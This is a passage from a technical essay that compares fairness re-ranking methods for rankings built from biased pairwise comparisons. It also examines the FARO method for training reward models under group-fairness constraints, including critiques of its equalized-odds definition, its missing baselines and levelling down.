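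One of its training losses compares (r_i − r_j)/(r_i + r_j), where r is a candidate's estimated strength, with the share of comparisons that i won minus the share that j won. In a Bradley-Terry model, the expected difference between those shares has the same form, with e raised to each candidate's perceived score in place of r. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the estimates toward the same biased scores that Rank Centrality recovers.

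Fairness-Aware PageRank is the only one of the four that uses group membership. It is based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a random walker follows links and sometimes restarts at a random page. *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2020) fixes the share of time the walker spends in the protected group. In the version that Ahnert and colleagues used, every step leads to that group with a fixed probability, φ.

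Suppose φ is 0.5 and the walker is at a candidate who has lost to one woman and four men. An ordinary walker would move to the woman with probability 1/5. The fair walker moves to each of the five winners with probability 1/8. With the remaining probability, 3/8, it jumps to a woman from the whole list, favouring those with high ordinary PageRank scores. The total chance of moving to a woman is 1/8 + 3/8, or one half. This is true at every step, so the walker spends half its time with women in the long run. If the groups are the same size, they get the same average score, which builds the equal-groups assumption into the ranking.

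The researchers also re-ranked the output of the three methods that ignore groups, using either FA*IR or EPIRA. Cachel and Rundensteiner introduced EPIRA in *Fairer Together* (2023) to combine many voters' rankings without giving one group of candidates much less exposure than another. EPIRA moves candidates within a finished ranking until the less visible group's exposure is at least a chosen fraction of the other group's.

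### Results on simulated candidates

FA*IR brought the two groups' exposure close together and made the rankings considerably more accurate. GNNRank followed by FA*IR had the lowest overall error of any combination and did better than Fairness-Aware PageRank, especially under rank-based selection. Fairness-Aware PageRank was more accurate than the three methods without re-ranking, but it placed slightly too many members of the underrated group near the top.

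The best target share for FA*IR was above 0.5, although each group made up half of the candidates. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the value as 0.6. The best target was probably higher than the group's actual share because the test is lenient. With the correction for repeated testing, a target of 0.5 guarantees the protected group only 40 places in a list of 100, while a target of 0.6 guarantees 50.

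FA*IR did not remove the error difference between the groups under rank-based selection, and it tended to make it larger. By the formula given earlier, the difference between the squared errors depends here only on mistakes within groups. FA*IR leaves those mistakes as they are, so

$$D_B^2 - D_A^2 = (D_B - D_A)(D_B + D_A)$$

stays the same. If FA*IR corrects mistakes between the groups, the sum of the errors falls and their difference has to grow. For example, errors of 0.42 and 0.38 might fall to 0.24 and 0.16. The difference doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, even though the ranking is now more accurate for both groups. The larger difference is therefore not a sign that FA*IR harmed anyone, but it does show that re-ranking can't replace the comparisons that a neglected group missed.

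Fairness-Aware PageRank kept the error difference small even under rank-based selection. In the run that the researchers plotted, however, it ranked less accurately within groups than Rank Centrality did.

EPIRA closed the exposure gap without reducing the error. The ten-person list shows how this can happen. The women's exposure starts at 61% of the men's, and FA*IR raises it to 71%. Moving W1 from sixth place to second would raise it to 86% but leave W2 and W3 in the last two places. Because top positions carry so much of the exposure, a few moves can meet an exposure target and still leave most of the bias in the ranking.

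Oversampling was unreliable because its apparent benefit under Rank Centrality faded as comparisons accumulated and required the right sampling rate. If the underrated group made up less than 45% or more than 55% of all candidates, only extreme sampling rates reduced the bias.

All the simulated raters were biased against the same group. If raters had opposite biases that cancelled out, neither group would be underrepresented near the top of the ranking, and FA*IR would have nothing to correct.

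### Results on real photographs

In the test with real raters, which used the age-matched photographs, Fairness-Aware PageRank again gave the underrated group, women, too much exposure. This time its error was higher than that of the methods that ignore gender, both overall and for women.

Ahnert and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of the bias. In the photographs, a man had a 62.7% chance of being judged older than a woman, while the favoured group in the simulation won 75% of its comparisons. With less bias to remove, the weaknesses of a method designed for web pages mattered more. Raters also compared each pair of photographs only once, so the data contained less information. GNNRank lost its advantage on these data as well.

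*Fair Pairs* had not yet matched the men and women by age, and suggested that the real age gap partly explained the poor result. Fairness-Aware PageRank still did worse than the other methods with ages matched, so the age gap can't have been the whole explanation.

A newer method might preserve more of the original order. In *FairRARI*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) point out that the locally fair versions of PageRank reach the target share, but not necessarily with the best possible scores. Their method alternates between an ordinary PageRank step and a move to the nearest scores that meet the target. They proved that it finds the optimal solution for PageRank's own objective, though directed graphs such as comparison graphs must meet an extra condition. The result could still be far from the true order if the target is wrong or the comparisons are biased.

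Ahnert and colleagues have no FA*IR result for the photographs because the software, which Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2020) describe in *FAIRSEARCH*, supports at most 400 candidates and crashed on their longer list. EPIRA did run but changed little. The evidence that FA*IR improves the accuracy of rankings recovered from comparisons therefore comes entirely from simulations with a strong bias and equal groups.

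The limit comes from the software, not the method, since Zehlike and colleagues had already used FA*IR to produce a list of 1,500. Running FA*IR on random subsets of 400 photographs would be an easy first test. An improvement is far from certain, given how Fairness-Aware PageRank performed and that FA*IR can overcorrect a small bias.

### Choosing one response

The graph-based methods are of little use for a reward model. GNNRank relies on candidates having opponents in common, and in typical reward data each response has only one opponent. Fairness-Aware PageRank could still produce scores by restarting its random walk, but with separate pairs those scores would depend only on which response won and which group each response belonged to.

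FA*IR starts from finished scores, so it doesn't need comparisons. It needs a finite list and a group label for every item. Best-of-n supplies the list, and a classifier could label the responses, for example by dialect. The difficulty is that best-of-n uses only the top-ranked response.

If the top response isn't from the protected group, the chance used in the test is F(0; 1, p), or 1 − p. FA*IR replaces the response only if this chance is no greater than α, which means that

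$$p \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With α = 0.1, FA*IR requires a protected reply in first place only if p is at least 0.9. Suppose a reward model penalises replies in African American English and a developer sets p to 0.5. FA*IR may move some of those replies up to fourth or seventh place, but the user sees only the first-place reply, which stays the same. If the developer raises p to 0.9, the user gets a reply in African American English whenever the sample contains one, whatever its quality. No value of p produces a mixture of these two outcomes across prompts.

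The binomial test could still be useful for the audit suggested earlier, in which a reward model scores equally good replies in two dialects. With 100 such pairs and a significance level of 0.1, fewer than 44 wins for the African American English version would be evidence of a penalty. The test assumes that the two groups are equally good, which is true of these pairs by construction but may not be true of ordinary samples, where replies with a given style or point of view may really be better or worse.

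### Training a policy

Policy training needs a number for each response, but FA*IR produces only an order. The developer could convert positions back into rewards with a rank-based method like the one in *InfAlign*, but the training signal would be strange because the same text would earn different rewards depending on what else the policy wrote. Suppose a protected response has the sixth-highest score out of ten. If it is the best protected response in the sample, FA*IR moves it up to fourth. If two other protected responses already rank above it, it stays sixth.

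FA*IR also can't promote responses that the policy didn't generate. If the policy writes in a dialect 5% of the time, 44% of samples of 16 responses will contain none in that dialect. This is less of a problem for hiring platforms, which usually have a large pool of candidates.

A developer who has group labels and good reason to think the groups are equal can add a constant to the lower-scoring group's rewards. This changes both the best-of-n choice and policy training, and the developer can make the constant as small as the evidence suggests. FA*IR would avoid the need to estimate that constant, but it would require a target share, p, that needs its own justification. When the items ranked are people, p can come from employment or election law, but there is no comparable source for the proper share of replies with bulleted lists.

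### Showing or labelling several responses

Re-ranking makes more sense when a system shows several responses at once. PRISM participants, for example, saw up to four replies to their opening prompt. If a chatbot offered the grieving user four replies, FA*IR with p = 0.5 would ensure that at least one was spiritual. This use doesn't require the equal-groups assumption, because the aim is to give the user a choice rather than to recover a true order.

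However, the rule might not help a smaller group. It first requires a protected response at the smallest k for which (1 − p)^k is no greater than α. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, that is position 11, so a list of four could leave out the group. A developer who wants one spiritual reply among four would do better to require one directly. FA*IR's statistical test is designed for longer lists, where some variation from chance is acceptable.

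The developer could also use a minimum share when choosing which responses to send to raters. If only the highest-scoring responses get labels, a dialect that the current reward model penalises will gradually disappear from the new data, much as the underrated candidates received fewer comparisons under rank-based selection. Reserving places for the dialect would help the next reward model tell good replies in it from bad ones. Pairs with one response in each dialect would also show how raters treat the difference. But the oversampling results suggest that more labels may not remove the bias, since raters who penalise the dialect will keep doing so.

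When several people rank the same few responses, as in some of the datasets described earlier, a developer may want to combine their rankings into one shortlist that represents more than one group of responses. *Fairness in Aggregation* presents an algorithm for finding the best such shortlist, with job candidates and recommended items as its examples. To apply it to chatbot responses, someone would still have to decide which groups of responses should be represented.

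## Training a reward model under fairness constraints

FA*IR changes a ranking after a model has produced its scores. A developer can instead build a fairness condition into the reward model's training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proposes FARO, which adds penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss for differences between groups.

### The loss and the constraints

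FARO needs a group label for every preference pair, which can describe the rater or the people mentioned in the prompt. The developer chooses a sensitive attribute, such as gender, that shouldn't affect how well the reward model works, and can also choose an unrestricted attribute that may affect it. For example, an educational chatbot may tailor its advice to a student's age but not their gender.

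For each pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the rater actually made:

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The ordinary loss, L, is the average of −log p. FARO solves

$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\nu \ge 0}\ \Big[ L(r) + \sum_j \nu_j\, c_j(r) \Big]$$

where c_j is the amount by which a gap between two groups exceeds its tolerance and ν_j is the weight on that penalty. Choi and colleagues define the gap in three ways:

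- Demographic parity compares the average of p over all of each group's pairs.
- Equalized odds compares two averages, one over the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and one over the pairs that it ranks incorrectly.
- Counterfactual fairness compares averages within each level of the unrestricted attribute, for example between men and women of the same age.

"Counterfactual fairness" usually means that a person's result would stay the same if they belonged to another group. FARO's version only compares averages for different people.

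The constraints use p because accuracy is hard to train on. A small change in the rewards usually leaves every pair in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change and provides no gradient for training. Choi and colleagues state that the gap in average p is an upper bound on the gap in accuracy, but this isn't always true. Suppose p is 0.6 for all of group A's pairs, 0.9 for half of group B's pairs, and 0.3 for the other half. Both groups average 0.6, but the model ranks all of group A's pairs correctly and only half of group B's.

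Comparing every pair of groups takes a lot of computation when there are many groups. For example, three genders and three employment categories make nine combined groups and 36 comparisons. FARO uses one group as a reference and compares the other eight with it. If each is within 0.02 of the reference, no two groups can differ by more than 0.04.

FARO alternates between training the reward model and updating the penalty weights. The weights start at zero, so the first round trains an ordinary reward model. FARO then raises the weight on each violated constraint in proportion to the violation, and lowers the weight on each constraint whose gap is within tolerance. It repeats this for a set number of rounds and averages the network parameters from all the rounds.

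Choi and colleagues bound how far the final model's gaps can exceed their tolerances. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and another is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size. If each of the 12 Middle Eastern and 892 White raters counted in PRISM supplied the same number of pairs, the second term would be almost nine times as large for the Middle Eastern group as for the White group.

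The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because it assumes that a model with averaged parameters violates the constraints no more than the individual models do on average. Suppose a tiny network has one unit that detects lists and adds 1 to the reward, and another that detects jargon and subtracts 1. Training from a different random start could swap the two units' roles. The two networks would give identical rewards, but averaging their parameters would cancel each unit's +1 against its −1, so every response would get the same reward. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018), which Choi and colleagues cite for their optimiser, avoids this problem by choosing at random among several trained models instead of averaging their parameters.

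### Parity as equal accuracy

In ordinary classification, demographic parity means that each group gets the same share of positive decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct. For example, a lender would approve the same share of male and female applicants. In FARO, the "positive decision" is agreeing with the rater, so demographic parity is a soft form of equal pair accuracy.

If the two responses are put in random order and the model predicts whether the rater chose the first, its average prediction is 50% for every group, so ordinary demographic parity holds automatically. Ordinary equalized odds compares groups' average predictions separately for pairs where the rater chose the first response and pairs where the rater chose the second. For each group, these two averages are its average p and 1 minus its average p. FARO's demographic parity is therefore equivalent to ordinary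 equalized odds here.

FARO's version of equalized odds is harder to justify. Equalized odds conditions on an outcome, and Choi and colleagues use whether the reward model ranked the pair correctly, which depends on p itself. The constraint then compares the model's confidence across groups when it's right and when it's wrong, but not how often it's right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 90% | 50% |
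| Average p on those pairs | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average p on the other pairs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average p on all pairs | 0.75 | 0.55 |

These groups satisfy FARO's equalized odds perfectly, although their accuracy differs by 40 percentage points. If the model ranks all of a group's pairs correctly, the average over incorrect pairs is undefined. The averages can also jump during training. Suppose a group has four correct pairs with p = 0.8 and one incorrect pair with p = 0.49. If the last value rises to 0.51, that pair joins the correct set and lowers its average from 0.8 to 0.74. The model has improved slightly, but the gap between this group and another may have grown.

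Even truly equal accuracy across groups does not remove a prejudice that the groups share, because a reward model that has learned the prejudice can agree with every group equally well.

### Experiments with three small models

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and tested them on questions about stereotypes. The questions come from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which covers nine kinds of social bias in the United States. In one, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model must choose who is bad at maths. The options are the girl, the boy and an answer such as "unknown", which is correct because nothing in the text shows who it is. Other questions include enough information to identify one of the people.

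On the ambiguous questions, the bias score is the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. For FARO, the answer was whichever option the reward model scored highest.

A second test used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention people with many different characteristics. For each prompt, a classifier rated the toxicity of the response that the reward model scored highest among ten samples (best-of-n). The reported score is the ratio of this toxicity to that of ordinary responses, so lower is better.

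| Model and measure | Original model | Parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, bias score | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini, bias score | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, bias score | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| Gemma-2-2b, toxicity ratio | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Phi-3-Mini, toxicity ratio | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
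| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, toxicity ratio | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Every constrained model did better than the original on both measures. But the groups in PRISM are raters, while those in BBQ are people described in the questions. Training a reward model to be equally accurate for male and female raters doesn't directly penalize it for favouring answers that assume girls are bad at maths. Choi and colleagues don't name the PRISM attribute they used.

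The larger problem is that comparing FARO's models with the original language model doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. FARO's models were also trained on PRISM and choose answers by reward, and either difference could have lowered the bias score. For example, PRISM raters may have preferred cautious answers. Isolating the constraint's effect requires a reward model trained on the same data without it. As Choi and colleagues describe the algorithm, its first round produces that model, so testing it would have required little extra work.

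The three versions of FARO used the same training data, and parity lowered Gemma's score much more than equalized odds did. This is some evidence that the choice of constraint matters, but the researchers don't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

#### What changed in Gemma's answers

Gemma's accuracy on the ambiguous questions barely changed, from 63.91% to 63.20% with parity. The accuracy and bias scores together imply that stereotyped answers fell from 25.4% to 21.8% of the total, while answers against the stereotype rose from 10.7% to 15.0%. More than half of the improvement in the bias score therefore came from additional wrong answers against the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

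Even these figures are uncertain. Choi and colleagues say they took Gemma's baseline from published results, and they list 83.20% as its accuracy on the questions with enough information. Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives 83.20% for the ambiguous questions and 69.31% for the questions with enough information. If Google's labels are right, FARO's models were about 20 points less accurate than the original Gemma on ambiguous questions, though the testing methods also differed. Google's report has no bias scores, so the bias score of 14.73 must come from another source.

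With the parity constraint, Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 42.14% to 46.55%, and its stereotyped answers fell from 34.9% to 31.3% without an increase in answers against the stereotype. This improvement is more convincing than Gemma's, but these results don't show that the constraint caused it.

The toxicity results have a similar weakness. People usually dislike toxic replies, so an unconstrained reward model might also choose less toxic ones. The ratio doesn't compare groups either, and toxicity could have fallen less for one group than for another. Choi and colleagues don't explain why the original Gemma model has a ratio of 0.712, although responses that no reward model has selected should have a ratio close to 1.

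#### Tests with a closer baseline

Choi and colleagues used a comparable baseline in a different task, predicting employment from US census survey data. The parity constraint reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, while adjusting the baseline's decisions afterwards reduced it to 0.026. Accuracy was 88.9% with the constraint and 87.7% without it, a difference smaller than the reported variation. This suggests the constraint can work as intended in classification. However, each person in the census data has a recorded employment status, whereas two raters may disagree about a preference without either being wrong.

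Zhao and colleagues compared a personalised reward model trained with a different fairness penalty to the same model trained without it. Their penalty reduces differences between users' reward distributions. On Personal-LLM, it raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point for the minority and 0.8 for the majority. On DSP, it lowered the minority's accuracy by 0.5 points and raised the majority's by 0.6. The penalty isn't FARO's and the users were simulated, but the small changes show why the missing baseline matters.

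### From a fair reward to a fair policy

Choi and colleagues also state a theorem that a policy trained on a FARO reward model will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. The theorem compares policies that start from the same language model and are trained with the same penalty for drifting from it.

Their proof begins with the formula for the ideal trained policy, which favours a response more strongly the larger its lead in reward. They conclude that smaller differences between groups in the reward model must produce smaller differences between groups in the policy. This doesn't follow, because the starting model may already serve the groups unequally.

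Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of labels, and each group labels its own prompt, which has two possible responses. Group A's labelers choose their more popular response 73% of the time, and group B's choose theirs 88% of the time. The starting model gives the popular response 50% of the time on group A's prompt and 27% of the time on group B's. The table shows the ideal policies with λ = 1. The constrained reward model is the one with the lowest loss under exact parity.

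| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward gap | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average p | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Policy gives the popular response | 73% | 73% |
| Constrained reward gap | 1.47 | 0.80 |
| Average p | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Policy gives the popular response | 81% | 45% |

The ordinary reward model is unequal by FARO's measure, but its larger gap for group B makes up for the poor starting model. The constraint removes that advantage and leaves the policy much less equal. The theorem is therefore false if we judge a policy by how often each group gets its popular response. It might hold under extra assumptions about the starting model, but Choi and colleagues don't make any.

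They also prove that policy training can widen the gap between groups by at most √(2D), where D measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). This limit is useful only when D is small. Choosing the best of ten responses can give a D of about 1.4 and so a limit of 1.67, but a gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1.

The main experiments use the reward model to pick an answer or a response without training a policy on it, so they don't test the theorem.

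### Levelling down

A reward model can satisfy a parity constraint by getting worse for the group it serves better, without improving for the other group. Philosophers call this levelling down.

Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of group A's pairs and 65% of group B's pairs correctly, with a reward gap of 2 on every pair. The average p is 0.73 for group A and 0.61 for group B. Shrinking the gaps on group A's pairs to 0.8 lowers its average to 0.61, which satisfies parity. The order within each pair doesn't change, so accuracy stays at 80% and 65%. In policy training, the smaller gaps have the same effect on group A's prompts as multiplying λ by 2.5, so the policy learns less from group A's preferences with no benefit to group B.

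To do this, the reward model needs information about the group of the person who labeled each pair. One version of FARO takes the group as an input. A model without that input could partly infer the group from the prompt, since Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced the topics they chose.

A reward model's accuracy on PRISM can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to fairness. After the first prompt in a conversation, participants compared two responses from the same language model, which were more alike than responses from different models. If one group had longer conversations, more of its pairs would be hard to rank. Equal accuracy might then require the reward model to do worse on the other group's easier pairs.

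Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found levelling down in two widely used fairness toolkits. They explain the harm with a hypothetical system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can flag more Black patients for screening until false alarms become too common. If a gap remains, they can close it only by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more cancers undetected in that group and helps no Black patients.

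Parity constrains the difference between two groups' rates, but not how high those rates are. An algorithm that must also keep overall accuracy high therefore often changes uncertain decisions in both groups, because this usually reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level.

The objection comes from moral philosophy. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) considers the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level is an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Parfit contrasts this with the view that benefits matter more the worse off a person is, which gives no reason to welcome the disaster.

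FARO's penalty rewards a decline in the better-served group's accuracy. A defender could answer that the loss also rewards accuracy, so FARO will level down only when the gain in equality outweighs the drop in accuracy. Some egalitarians make a similar defence, that levelling down is always worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that a theory can still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better, and the same reply applies to FARO's penalty.

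Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A reward model could be trained to reach an average p of at least 0.65 in every group, with a penalty only for groups below that level. The alternating training would work the same way, and the penalty would never reward lowering a group's average. If the two groups want different responses, the better-served group could still do worse, but this would result from improving the other group's average. The minimum must also be achievable for groups with noisier labels.

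Choi and colleagues report only how much each constraint reduced the gap, without giving the groups' averages before and after training. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise this way of reporting results because it hides who gained and who lost. Each group's accuracy with and without the constraint would show whether FARO had reduced the gap by making any group's accuracy worse.

### Which group gets its way

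In the earlier example of a majority and a minority that disagreed on 30% of prompts, a reward model could be equally accurate for both by agreeing with each on half of the disputed prompts. The constraint doesn't determine which half each group gets, so the model could match the minority on religion and the majority on formatting, or the reverse, with the same accuracy. Members of the minority might care far more about religion, but every pair counts equally towards accuracy.

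Under FARO's soft version, a model can also satisfy parity by giving both responses to a disputed prompt the same reward, so that p is 0.5 whichever one the rater preferred. Best-of-n still has to return one response, though, and a tiny difference in reward could decide which.

In PRISM, only one person judged the responses to each prompt, so the constraint can't single out the disputed prompts. Suppose the reward model predicts the majority's preference on every disputed subject. Its accuracy for the minority is then at most 70%. It could equalise the groups' accuracy by also getting 30% of the majority's pairs wrong, but the minority would still not get its preferred response on any disputed subject. This solution satisfies the parity constraint, although the ordinary loss discourages it because of the added errors.
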